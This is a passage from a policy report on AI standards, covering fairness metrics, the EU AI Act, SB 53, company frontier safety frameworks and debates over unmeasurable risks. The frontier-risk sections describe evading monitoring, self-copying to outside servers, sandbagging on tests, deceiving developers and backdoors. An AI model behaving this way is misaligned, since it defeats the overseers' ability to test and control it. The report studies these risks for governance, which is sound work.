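| Lend to everyone who would repay | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0.63 | 8 of 8 | 5 of 5 | 0 |
| Refuse two good borrowers in A | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0.83 | 6 of 8 | 5 of 5 | 0 |
| Approve two more people in B | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0.88 | 8 of 8 | 5 of 5 | 2 |

The bank can pass both tests by approving two more people in group B, as in the last row of the table. However, those two people default, which costs the bank money and damages their credit records. The groups would also differ on a third measure, which compares how the system treats people who would default, because the bank lends to two of the five in group B and neither of the two in group A.

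These figures are exact, but they don't show which policy is fair. As with the recruitment tool, that depends on whether the bank may take the difference between the groups as given. Doing so seems reasonable if the difference has an innocent cause, but much less so if people in group B repay less often because earlier lenders charged them more. Choosing a measure is therefore a value judgement about who should bear the burden of an existing inequality.

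A bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it cannot calculate equal opportunity from its own records alone. It has to estimate the missing figures or lend to some applicants it would normally refuse. The four-fifths rule needs only a count of approvals. A committee might prefer it because auditors could check it easily, but that would be a poor reason to choose one idea of fairness over another.

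### Who should choose the measure?

Article 10 of the Act requires providers to examine their training and test data for possible bias and to take steps to prevent and mitigate it. The legal scholars Davis and Schmidt argue in *Standardised bias?* (2025) that lawmakers have in effect handed the difficult questions about bias to bodies whose expertise is mainly technical. CEN-CENELEC has adopted an international technical specification on unwanted bias, but Davis and Schmidt find that it avoids directly addressing what bias is and how to mitigate it properly.

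While the EU AI Act was still a draft, the digital rights group EDRi, the consumer body ANEC and the European Disability Forum argued that standards bodies should not address fundamental rights at all. EDRi's *The role of standards and standardisation processes* calls these rights "clearly beyond the expertise and remit" of the European standards organisations, which it describes as private bodies dominated by industry. The groups would limit standards to technical performance, documentation and processes, and leave any interpretation of rights to democratic institutions.

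Galvagna argues that the draft AI Act departed from how EU product law normally works. Legislators normally set the acceptable level of a hazard, and standards bodies work out how to meet it. An EU law on boats, for example, specifies the maximum noise in decibels. The draft Act required only an "appropriate level of accuracy" from a biometric identification system, which left the political decision about what was appropriate to somebody else. Galvagna interviewed only a small number of experts and was writing about the Commission's proposal, but the final Act doesn't set a numerical limit on discrimination either.

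Pouget and Zuhdi report that the people writing standards at CEN and CENELEC were reluctant to set thresholds for risks to fundamental rights because they felt they had neither the expertise nor the authority to interpret legislation.

Pouget and Zuhdi nevertheless want AI standards to be much more detailed. They argue that vague standards make compliance expensive and enforcement inconsistent, and that small companies suffered most from unclear requirements in the EU's data protection law. For comparison, they cite the Commission's specification for medical tests that diagnose conditions such as HIV. It sets out how many experiments to run, whether experts or laypeople should administer the test, which metrics to record and what thresholds the test must exceed, so a manufacturer can tell whether its product passes. By contrast, the Commission's own research centre examined eight promising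 AI standards and rated them all middling or poor for maturity and detail.

The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Pouget and Zuhdi accept that a technical committee may be the wrong body to set limits on discrimination, and suggest that the Commission could set them with help from civil society. For instance, it could decide that a consistent 20% disparity between groups in a job-evaluation system's scores requires further investigation, and set a much lower threshold for access to medical care.

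This seems the best of the available answers. The Commission, unlike a standards committee, is accountable to the European Parliament. It is also wiser to investigate a disparity than to treat it as an automatic failure. In lending, this approach would flag the bank that lends to everyone who would repay, and investigators could then look at why repayment rates differ. But the Commission would still have to choose a measure for each use, and Davis and Schmidt warn that fairness depends so much on context that useful guidance may require a great many documents.

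So far the Commission has mostly tried to improve the committees. In January 2025 it released a draft of its revised request, in which it told CEN and CENELEC to gather relevant expertise in fundamental rights and data protection. Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman about how the Commission ensures that the standard-setting process is transparent, inclusive and accountable. In November 2026 the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

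ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) commends the standard for turning legal requirements into practical, verifiable processes. ANEC's involvement is consistent with its earlier criticism, since a quality management standard can require a company to check for bias without specifying which inequalities are acceptable.

### Fairness standards for language models

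Roberts and Ziosi, both at Oxford, examined whether international standards could make large language models fairer. They interviewed 50 experts, including people who write standards, people at rival organisations, and users in government and industry. They chose this mix because standards-makers have an interest in promoting their own institutions. The interviewees generally agreed that standards could play some role, but doubted that standards bodies could handle a question as dependent on values as fairness.

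One interviewee explained that standards bodies are used to purely technical questions, where a committee can name a metric and say what is safe. Some committees respond to harms that are hard to measure by redefining them. In one technical report, ISO and the IEC treat bias as a special case of inaccuracy and do not deal directly with fairness. In the loan example, the bank that lends to everyone who would repay makes no errors, so it would not be biased under a definition based on accuracy, but it would still be suspected of discrimination under the four-fifths rule.

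National laws complicate any international threshold. An interviewee claimed that deploying a standard based on the four-fifths rule would be illegal in the United Kingdom. Roberts and Ziosi do not give the legal reasoning, but the loan example suggests one possible explanation. The bank satisfies the rule only by treating people from different groups differently even when they are equally likely to repay.

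Language models also make the existing metrics harder to apply, because they produce text rather than a yes or no. Suppose the bank uses a language model to summarise each application for a loan officer. The model might describe the same pattern of earnings as "flexible" for one applicant and "unstable" for another. It has no approval rate to compare, because the officer makes the decision, but its choice of adjective may influence that decision without anyone noticing. Researchers have spent years studying bias in systems that sort people into categories, but they agree much less about bias in text.

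ISO standards take between 18 and 36 months to develop, and an AI model may change several times before the committee finishes. Participation is also uneven. One interviewee said that people backed by large technology companies are paid to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five. Efforts to include more people have sometimes slowed the work further, because newcomers reopened questions that the committee had almost settled.

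Roberts and Ziosi conclude that ISO and similar bodies should concentrate on well-established problems and write higher-level standards for processes and management. Faster organisations, such as industry consortia and government AI safety institutes, would develop the detailed tests. An ISO standard could then require a company to look for bias and record its findings even before anyone agreed on a test, and the company could adopt better tests as they appeared.

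The proposal makes sense for technical detail, such as how many prompts a test should contain. It works less well for choosing what to measure, because a consortium that designs a fairness test also has to decide which differences between groups count as unfair. Civil society would probably have even less influence in a consortium than at ISO. The evidence is also limited to the views of 50 insiders on one kind of harm. Roberts and Ziosi did not test whether companies that follow a process standard build fairer models, and without such a study nobody knows how much protection the process clauses provide.

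## How do frontier AI rules and company policies treat catastrophic risks?

Frontier models are the most capable AI models of their time. The worst harms people fear from them, such as an AI-assisted biological attack, have no known frequency. The EU and California have nevertheless written rules that name these harms. These rules and the developers' own policies take a similar approach. They measure what a model can do and leave the probability of a catastrophe to judgement.

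### Which risks does the EU Code of Practice name?

The EU's AI Act has separate duties for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, can spread at scale and has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact can come from the model's reach or from "actual or reasonably foreseeable" harm to health, safety, security, rights or society. The definition contains no metric, and a harm that has never happened can qualify if it is reasonably foreseeable.

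Providers can follow a code of practice to meet these duties. According to the European Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, independent experts prepared the code, and companies that sign it get more legal certainty than those that prove compliance in other ways. The list of signatories includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Meta. xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security.

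Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, list four risks that a signatory must always assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents that a model makes easier or more harmful
- loss of control, which means "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model"
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks that a model enables
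- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

A provider cannot drop one of these risks on the grounds that nobody has yet suffered the harm.

Signatories must also search for other systemic risks, using evidence such as past incidents, near misses, forecasts and expert interviews. The chapter's examples include major accidents, harm to public mental health and the concentration of power. Model tests must include open-ended work that might reveal unexpected behaviour.

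One of the chapter's recitals invokes the precautionary principle for risks that cannot yet be fully assessed from scientific data, and concludes that providers should extrapolate from current trends when identifying risks. For example, if the number of schoolchildren using a model doubled every few months, the provider should consider the effects at the scale expected next year, even if this year's data showed no harm.

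In a statement that accompanies the Future of Life Institute's online copy, *Safety & Security Chapter*, the drafters assume these duties will fall on only about 5 to 15 companies. However, the Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the drafters cite estimates that hundreds of models will pass that threshold within a few years.

### Qualitative estimates and measurable tiers

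Signatories must estimate the probability and severity of harm for every systemic risk they identify, but they may do so in words. One sample estimate reads "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high". Signatories cannot omit an estimate the way the hospital in the earlier example could leave a row of its risk ranking blank. But an official who reads "unlikely" may be no better able than the bank's auditor to tell whether the estimate is right.

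The chapter is stricter about how a provider decides whether a risk is acceptable. The provider must define measurable "tiers" of risk in terms of the model's capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. If tiers do not suit a risk, the provider may use other criteria, unless it is one of the four specified risks.

A provider may therefore describe the chance of a biological attack as "unlikely" without giving a number, but it still needs a measurable tier for that risk. The tier can be measured because it describes what the model can do, not how likely an attack is. For loss of control, a tier might be a model's ability to copy itself to an outside server during a test without setting off an alarm. Testers can count how often the model succeeds, even though nobody knows how often this would happen in real use.

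Harm to users' mental health is not one of the four risks, and it may build up over millions of conversations without depending on any single ability of the model. For this harm, a provider could set a different kind of criterion, for example by restricting access if regular surveys showed that heavy users' mental health was getting worse.

Signatories also have to add a safety margin, because their measurements may be wrong. The margin should allow for improvements to the model after the assessment, tests that missed some of what the model could do, and users who get around the safeguards. Each provider sets the size of its margin. If a tier begins at success on 50% of test tasks, a provider whose earlier tests had understated models' success rates by up to 15 percentage points might act once a model reaches 35%.

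If a risk is not acceptable, the signatory must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment before it proceeds. This is much firmer than NIST's advice to stop when catastrophic risks are "present". The signatory still decides how much risk is acceptable, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that it must decide in advance, so it cannot freely adjust its tolerance just before a release. This safeguard is useful but incomplete, because the signatory may later change its framework as long as it records how and why.

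### How does California define a catastrophe?

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The text, available as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) in a database of AI laws, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a disaster of a certain size. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

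- provide expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The figures in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk measure only severity. The law attaches no probability to "foreseeable" or "material", so two developers could agree that a model might contribute to 10,000 deaths and still disagree about whether the risk was material. This vagueness has an advantage, because biological attacks would probably have fallen outside the law if lawmakers had asked for a calculated probability.

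SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes some harms that would be easier to count. If a model contributed to one death in each of 200 separate incidents, those deaths would not meet the definition, because no single incident is large enough. A $2 billion cyberattack in which a human hacker directed the model at every step would not meet it either, although the EU Code's category of cyber offence would cover that attack. SB 53 also excludes risks from information that people can find in a substantially similar form outside AI models.

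California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. The framework describes how they define and assess thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but the law sets no thresholds itself. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures. SB 53 therefore works mainly by making a company's own promises enforceable. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

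The framework also has to describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards and industry best practices. If a NIST or ISO document omits a risk, the developer's framework, which California enforces, could therefore omit it too.

Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. One type of incident, which doesn't require an injury, occurs when a model uses deception to subvert its developer's controls in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, except in a test designed to provoke this behavior. Over time, these reports could begin to provide the incident data that estimates of loss of control now lack.

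### How does a capability threshold work?

A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards. Anthropic built its first policy around such thresholds in September 2023 and calls them "if-then" commitments. For instance, if a model's knowledge of biology could help someone create a dangerous weapon, then stricter safeguards against misuse and theft should follow.

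The developer first chooses a harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reproduces an example from Meta's framework, in which an AI system breaks into a well-protected corporate network entirely without human help, for a purpose such as demanding a ransom. The developer then lists the abilities this would require, which might include finding unknown software flaws and moving between computers undetected.

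Next, the developer tests for those abilities. Suppose testers build a copy of a company's network, give the model the tools a real attacker would have, and find that it takes over the network in 12 of 20 attempts. If the developer set its threshold at 10, the model has crossed it. The developer then applies the safeguards it promised, such as blocking requests to attack networks, limiting access to vetted customers, and better protecting the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft.

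The test result, 60%, measures the model's ability under laboratory conditions. It does not show how many criminal groups will try such an attack, how many will get past the safeguards, or whether real networks are as hard to break into as the copy. If they are, and if between 1 and 100 groups try each year and between 1% and 10% of them get past the safeguards, the expected number of successful attacks is between 0.006 and 6 a year. A threshold lets the developer act without knowing these figures, because the choice of safeguards depends only on the test result.

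For loss of control, evaluators lack information about the model's behaviour more than about criminals. A test can show that a model can switch off its monitoring, but not whether it would in ordinary use. Samwald and colleagues call such tendencies "propensities". Providers may include them in their risk tiers but do not have to. A model may also detect that it is being tested and deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging, so a low score is weak evidence of safety.

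Anthropic has partly moved away from relying on thresholds for this or similar reasons. According to its log of policy updates, the company committed to writing reports on the risk of sabotage for its most capable models, rather than "rely solely" on capability assessments. It published one for Claude Opus 4.6. Such a report can combine different kinds of evidence, but readers have to judge the whole argument instead of checking a score against a limit.

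### Risks that companies leave out

Measurability also influences which harms get a threshold. Stelling and colleagues found that OpenAI and Meta include a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) concentrates on three Tracked Categories, including biological and chemical capabilities. The Decoder reported that OpenAI puts risks that are poorly understood or hard to evaluate into separate Research Categories. These risks include models that copy themselves, deliberately underperform in evaluations or bypass safety mechanisms, and OpenAI is working on tests for them.

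This is a reasonable way to organise research, but it leaves some of the risks closest to loss of control without a threshold to trigger safeguards. The EU Code, by contrast, requires measurable tiers for four risks, including loss of control, so a signatory has to find something to measure or fail to meet the commitment.

Cohere, a smaller developer, goes further than OpenAI and excludes risks from autonomous or self-replicating models. It argues that studies of these risks use limited methods and often don't clearly explain how harm would occur. That criticism was fair for much of the research at the time, but weak studies are a poor reason to conclude that a risk is low. Cohere has signed the EU Code, so it would have to assess loss of control if it released a model with systemic risk.

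Persuasion has had a similar history. OpenAI's first framework had a threshold for it, but the second version dropped it because, in OpenAI's view, persuasion did not fit the criteria for severe harm. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz found that argument "entirely unpersuasive" in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. The EU Code includes much of this risk under harmful manipulation, so OpenAI has agreed to assess it in Europe even though its main framework does not track it.

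### What if tests cannot rule a capability out?

OpenAI's framework has two levels of capability, High and Critical. According to The Decoder, a High model needs safeguards before deployment, and a Critical model also needs them during development. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a further document to show how its practices align with SB 53 and the EU Code, and described the framework as the foundation of its approach.

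In August 2026 OpenAI had to apply the framework to an unreleased model called Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that a few days of internal tests had shown significant advances in coding and cybersecurity. Based on these results and expert assessments, the company concluded that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities".

This is a lower standard of proof than a demonstration. Suppose a model crosses a threshold if it can break into ten kinds of well-defended system, and testers have had time to try only four, all of which the model broke into. Under a rule that requires proof of the ability, the model stays below the threshold, but if the rule requires the developer to rule the ability out, the developer has to treat the model as though it might be above. The developer can then act on an incomplete measurement, but will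 sometimes restrict a model that was safe.

OpenAI acted before it was certain that its Astra model met its Critical threshold for cybersecurity risk. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls, Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the threshold, along with a July attack by the company's own agents on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company designated Astra its first Critical model on 1 September. It began a limited release two days later.

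The release did not necessarily break the framework, which requires more safeguards when a model crosses a threshold but does not ban deployment. But "cannot rule out" referred to what Astra could do, and OpenAI gave no probability that someone would use it in a catastrophic attack. An internal advisory group evaluates whether safeguards are sufficient, and OpenAI's management makes the final decision.

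A developer can also change its commitments. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic's February 2026 policy rewrite dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. SB 53 does not forbid a material change like this, but it requires the developer to justify the change publicly.

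### How thorough are the companies' frameworks?

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI assessed the frameworks of twelve companies that had committed at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish them. They scored each framework on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scores 0% on a criterion if it does not mention the practice, 10% if it barely acknowledges it, and 100% if it meets the highest possible standard. Firm commitments score higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

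Anthropic scored highest overall at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best existing practice on every criterion.

| Part of risk management | Median score | Score with every best existing practice |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
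| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The difference between the last two columns is largest for governance, where companies could improve a great deal by copying one another. Even if they did, they would score lowest on analysis, and Stelling and colleagues suggest that the necessary practices may still be under development. Analysis includes defining risk tolerance, or how much risk a company accepts. Every company scored below 25% on this, and many used words such as "severe" without saying what would count as severe.

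No company scored above 10% on finding previously unknown risks. Amazon and G42 mention that adversarial testing may reveal new risks, and NVIDIA says it may test for "emerging risks", but none of the twelve companies describes a process for finding new categories of risk. Seven of them have since signed at least the safety chapter of the EU Code, which requires open-ended testing and a structured search for risks. They may describe that work in other documents, such as the one OpenAI published in May 2026.

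Stelling and colleagues also called companies' mitigations for loss of control "vastly underdeveloped" and found that companies mostly described open research questions. A threshold for loss of control offers little protection if the developer does not yet know which safeguards to apply once a model crosses it.

Stelling and colleagues scored only the published frameworks, so the scores do not measure how safe the companies are. A company with good but undocumented practices would score badly, and one that broke its promises could score well. The benchmark is deliberately ambitious, and scoring involved judgement. SaferAI had also helped to write G42's framework, which came third. AI Lab Watch, a separate project that uses other evidence, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, while SaferAI gave them almost the same score.

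SaferAI's first assessment, in 2024, drew on all the documents companies had published, so its results are not directly comparable with those of the newer assessment. The newer assessment covers Anthropic's May 2025 policy, not the rewritten version from February 2026.

Stelling and colleagues also did not judge whether thresholds were set at the right level, so a company could earn a good score for a clear threshold that was too high for a dangerous model to reach. They report that xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, which the company removed from the final version of August 2025. Grok 4, which xAI had released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests.

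## Why confine standards to measurable harms?

The EU and California have rules that cover risks with no known frequency. In Washington, politicians from both parties have asked for better evidence first, and the Trump administration wants the government's AI centre to focus on demonstrable risks.

### The 2023 letter to NIST

On 14 December 2023, three Republican and three Democratic leaders of the House Science Committee wrote to the director of NIST, which was setting up the AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) and planned to pay outside groups for research. *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence* (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, 2023) quotes their main complaints. The members wrote that findings in AI safety research were "often self-referential" and lacked the quality that comes from answering expert criticism, and that researchers disagreed about the field's scope and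 definitions.

The members wanted metrics but did not expect them soon. They wrote that developing new tests with "appropriate metrics" for the trustworthiness of successive language models "could itself take years", even without considering how different industries use the models. They told NIST not to rush, and to hold the researchers it funded to the same scientific standards as other recipients of federal money.

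The letter was partly about a particular grant. Politico's *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* reported that NIST had told committee staff it intended to fund two groups without apparent competition. According to Politico's sources, one was RAND, a think tank that had received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy is a major funder of effective altruism, a movement that puts unusual weight on preventing catastrophes. NIST replied that it was exploring a competitive process and had made no decisions.

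An anonymous AI policy professional at a major technology company told Politico that the committee was "truly dedicated to measurement science", and that the existential risk community (people who study threats to humanity's survival) did not meet that standard. "There's no benchmarks that they're using," this person said. The speaker did not represent the committee and worked in the industry that new standards would affect.

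It is also out of date as a description of AI safety in general. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, and documents many failures in them. A critic today would therefore complain more about the quality of benchmarks than about a lack of them.

In the letter, the six signers ask for better evidence but do not say that unmeasured risks are unreal. A dispute over research grants also does not settle what a standard should cover. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat and one of the signers, addressed that question more directly in September 2024, when she said in House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024) that any AI risk framework "should be based on empirical data and fit for purpose". This requirement would rule out pure speculation, but interviews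 and incident reports are also empirical data, even when they give no probability.

### What does "demonstrable" mean?

The centre's focus on "demonstrable risks" dates from June 2025, when the U.S. Department of Commerce announced the change to CAISI in its *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. In it, Lutnick complains that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The department lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples but gives no criterion for deciding whether a risk is demonstrable.

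Lofgren had used the same word, "demonstrable", for a very different list of risks. In August 2024 she wrote to the California state senator Scott Wiener about SB 1047, his bill to make developers test the largest models for the capability to cause catastrophic harm. She supported protection against "demonstrable risks to public safety" (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024), and her examples were misinformation, discrimination, nonconsensual deepfakes, environmental damage and job losses. She saw little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties.

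Biological risk therefore went from being listed as doubtful to being listed as demonstrable in less than a year. The 2023 letter had also cited a RAND report on AI and biological risks as a worrying example of research without academic peer review. The evidence may have improved by 2025, but the Commerce Department cited none, so readers cannot tell whether the science had changed or only the government's position.

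"Demonstrable" could mean at least three things:

- The harm has already happened. Discrimination qualifies, and an AI-assisted biological attack does not.
- A test can show the ability or behaviour that would lead to the harm. Both of those risks qualify, but mass unemployment probably does not, because no laboratory can reproduce a labour market.
- Somebody can estimate how likely the harm is. Very few of the risks in this dispute qualify.

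The Commerce Department's examples fit the test-based meaning best, but so would some loss-of-control risks.

The department also told the centre to assess foreign AI systems for "the possibility of backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior", which even this meaning does not cover. A backdoor is a hidden feature that makes a model misbehave when it receives a secret signal. Testers who don't know the signal may find nothing, however many tests they run. Looking for backdoors is still sensible, but it means investigating a danger before anyone has demonstrated it.

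A usable criterion would state what someone has to demonstrate and how. For example, a standard might cover a risk once an independent team has reproduced the dangerous ability under conditions close to real use. Developers and critics could then argue about whether the evidence meets the criterion, which would be more productive than arguing about whether the risk sounds like science fiction.

### Agreement between assessors

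People who want to limit standards to measurable harms often start from enforcement. Anthropic (2023) called effective measurement tools "a necessary precursor for sensible AI policy" when it argued for strengthening NIST. Lofgren similarly objected that SB 1047 would make developers liable based on guidance that did not yet exist, when they had no standardised way to confirm whether a system could cause the harms in the bill.

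Suppose a standard requires that a model "shall not pose an unacceptable risk of assisting a biological attack". Two assessors could read the same documents and disagree about whether the model passes. Neither can prove the other wrong, so the developer will hire the lenient one next time, and a competitor with a safer model may fail because it hired the strict one. No developer should have to risk a fine under a clause when the result depends on which assessor it hires.

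But the clause is a performance requirement without a metric. A committee could instead write a process requirement, such as "Before release, two biologists with no financial interest in the developer shall test the model for help with the listed laboratory tasks, and the developer shall record its reasons for release." Assessors could agree on whether the biologists did the work, who paid them and whether the reasons are on file. They might still disagree about whether the reasons were good, so the argument also applies to process requirements, but with much less force.

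Before publishing a clause, a standards body could test whether assessors apply it consistently by giving the same file to ten of them, working separately. If nine reach the same verdict, the clause is probably clear enough to enforce. If they split five to five, the body should rewrite it. This test measures the clarity of the clause, which is possible even when nobody can measure the risk.

Agreement between assessors is also of limited value. Any two assessors can calculate the four-fifths ratio for a lender and get the same answer, but as the loan example showed, the ratio does not establish whether the lender is fair. A standard that accepted only requirements with a high rate of agreement would favour things that are easy to count.

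### The credibility of a standards body

A second argument, based on the 2023 letter, is about trust. Much of NIST's guidance is voluntary, so its influence depends on companies and courts believing the agency gets things right. If NIST endorsed a test for dangerous AI that turned out to measure nothing useful, people might reasonably doubt its work on encryption or medical devices as well. The members' warning that "scientific merit and transparency must remain a paramount consideration" makes most sense as an attempt to protect NIST's reputation.

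Data & Society, a research institute that studies the social effects of technology, cites the congressional letter in its *Response to RFI Related to NIST's Assignments Under the AI Executive Order* (2024) and agrees that AI safety methods are contested and lack scientific validity. It wants NIST to build consensus around methods that are empirically sound and protect people's rights, rather than leave the subject alone.

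Protecting its credibility is a good reason for NIST to avoid endorsing weak tests, but a much weaker reason to avoid mentioning the risks those tests are meant to measure. A weather service would lose credibility if it guessed that a storm had a 73% chance of turning inland, but not if it said that the storm might turn inland and that it couldn't yet estimate the odds. NIST could name a risk, state how good the evidence is and decline to give a number. It could also lose credibility by staying silent about a danger that later killed people.

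Confining standards to measurable harms would not protect NIST from other threats to its reputation. In May 2026 CAISI announced new testing agreements with three companies, and Chris Fall, then its director, called "independent, rigorous measurement science" essential to understanding frontier AI. By November the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Two former officials said the White House had recently asked officials at the centre to report informally to one of its own offices.

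Critics told ABC News they feared the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought the arrangement might bring the centre more prominence and money. Either way, outsiders cannot check unpublished research, even if it concerns only measurable risks. Congress asked in August why the reports had stopped.

Secure funding and a clear legal mandate would probably do more for the centre's credibility than a narrower list of risks. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the House Science Committee voted unanimously in June 2026 for a bill to write the centre into law. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, had signed the 2023 letter. The committee postponed possible changes to funding levels.

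### Probabilities for events without precedent

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have made the most detailed case against relying on estimates of unprecedented risks. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider how a forecaster could justify to a sceptic a probability of human extinction from AI.

The usual way to estimate a risk is to count similar events. An insurer estimates a driver's chance of a crash from the records of similar drivers, which statisticians call a reference class. The estimate might vary by 20% depending on the records used, which the insurer can tolerate. No such records exist for extinction from AI. Forecasters have tried animal extinctions and the industrial revolution as substitutes, but neither helps much in predicting whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control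 of it.

A good theory can sometimes make up for missing records. No asteroid impact in recorded history has been catastrophic for humanity, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts. They can work out how frequency falls as size increases and extrapolate to impacts large enough to cause a global catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor see no comparable theory for technological progress and government.

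Risks that cannot be measured have to be estimated by judgement. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records of prediction, for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median was 3% for the AI experts and 0.38% for the superforecasters. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, and another quarter said 0.25% or less. The participants had months to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

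Narayanan and Kapoor show why policymakers can't settle the disagreement about rare events by trusting whoever has the best record. Two hypothetical forecasters know the true probability of everything they are asked about, and those probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always reports the true probability. The other never goes below 1%, and so exaggerates a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of 10,000.

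The two forecasters' answers differ only for events with a true probability below 1%, which make up 1% of all events. Under the logarithmic score, a common way of grading forecasts, their expected scores on those events differ by only about 0.01. Averaged over all events, the gap is about 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. Luck moves the score on a single forecast by about 0.3, so it takes on the order of 100 million forecasts to be confident which forecaster is better. With the Brier score, which uses squared errors, it takes about a trillion. A forecaster could therefore greatly exaggerate rare dangers and still keep an excellent record.

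Hickman (2024) replied to the essay in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* while working for the forecasting website Metaculus. She argues that people who reject probabilities still make forecasts, but in vaguer terms. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor refer to policies that would help "even if the risk is negligible", and readers may disagree about what "negligible" means. Writing down a number also lets people say how much a particular event would change their minds.

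In one of Hickman's examples, you put the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a million, and she puts it at 10%. You think there is a 1% chance that an AI-assisted cyberattack will shut down the US power grid for a day. If that happened, you would raise your estimate of the chance of catastrophe to one in a thousand. She already expects such an attack, so she would raise hers only to 10.2%. A policymaker can learn from this which events you and she disagree about.

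The first set of numbers is inconsistent. If there is a 1% chance of an event that would lead you to put the risk at one in a thousand, the risk now must be at least one in 100,000, ten times your stated estimate. The mistake is visible only because Hickman wrote the numbers down, and nobody could have caught it in the sentence "the risk is very low". Her case for clarity is therefore sound, although clear estimates can still be badly wrong.

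Hickman also points out that Metaculus users put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine at 34% in mid-December 2021 and 70% on 11 February 2022, thirteen days before it happened. Newspapers gave conflicting predictions over the same period. The forecasters succeeded, but invasions have plenty of precedents and the forecasters learned within weeks whether they were right, and neither is true of extinction.

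Narayanan and Kapoor have the stronger argument about extinction estimates. A standard should not contain a clause that depends on whether the probability of extinction is 0.4% or 3%. But their conclusion is too narrow to justify leaving unprecedented risks out of standards. They object to governments restricting people's freedom based on such estimates, but accept that forecasts "may be helpful to companies and other private decision makers", who are the main users of a voluntary standard.

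They also want governments to adopt policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. A requirement to record dangerous incidents would probably pass this test, but a ban on new models would not. Capability thresholds don't depend on a probability of catastrophe either, although someone still has to judge where to set them.

An unreliable estimate also doesn't show that a risk is small. A reader commenting on the essay asks whether uncertainty "cuts both ways", since someone who distrusts high estimates should also distrust low ones. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people who propose restrictions have to justify the estimates behind them. This is a reasonable rule for a ban, but too demanding for a clause that only requires a company to investigate, because investigating is how the company would get better evidence.

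In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp also criticise the study of existential risk for relying on simplistic models of threats and for multiplying uncertain probabilities by enormous losses. They say these methods move it away from best practice in disaster planning and climate science. Disaster planners also deal with events they cannot predict precisely, so this criticism seems to be more a reason to borrow better methods than to drop the subject.

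### Attention to present harms

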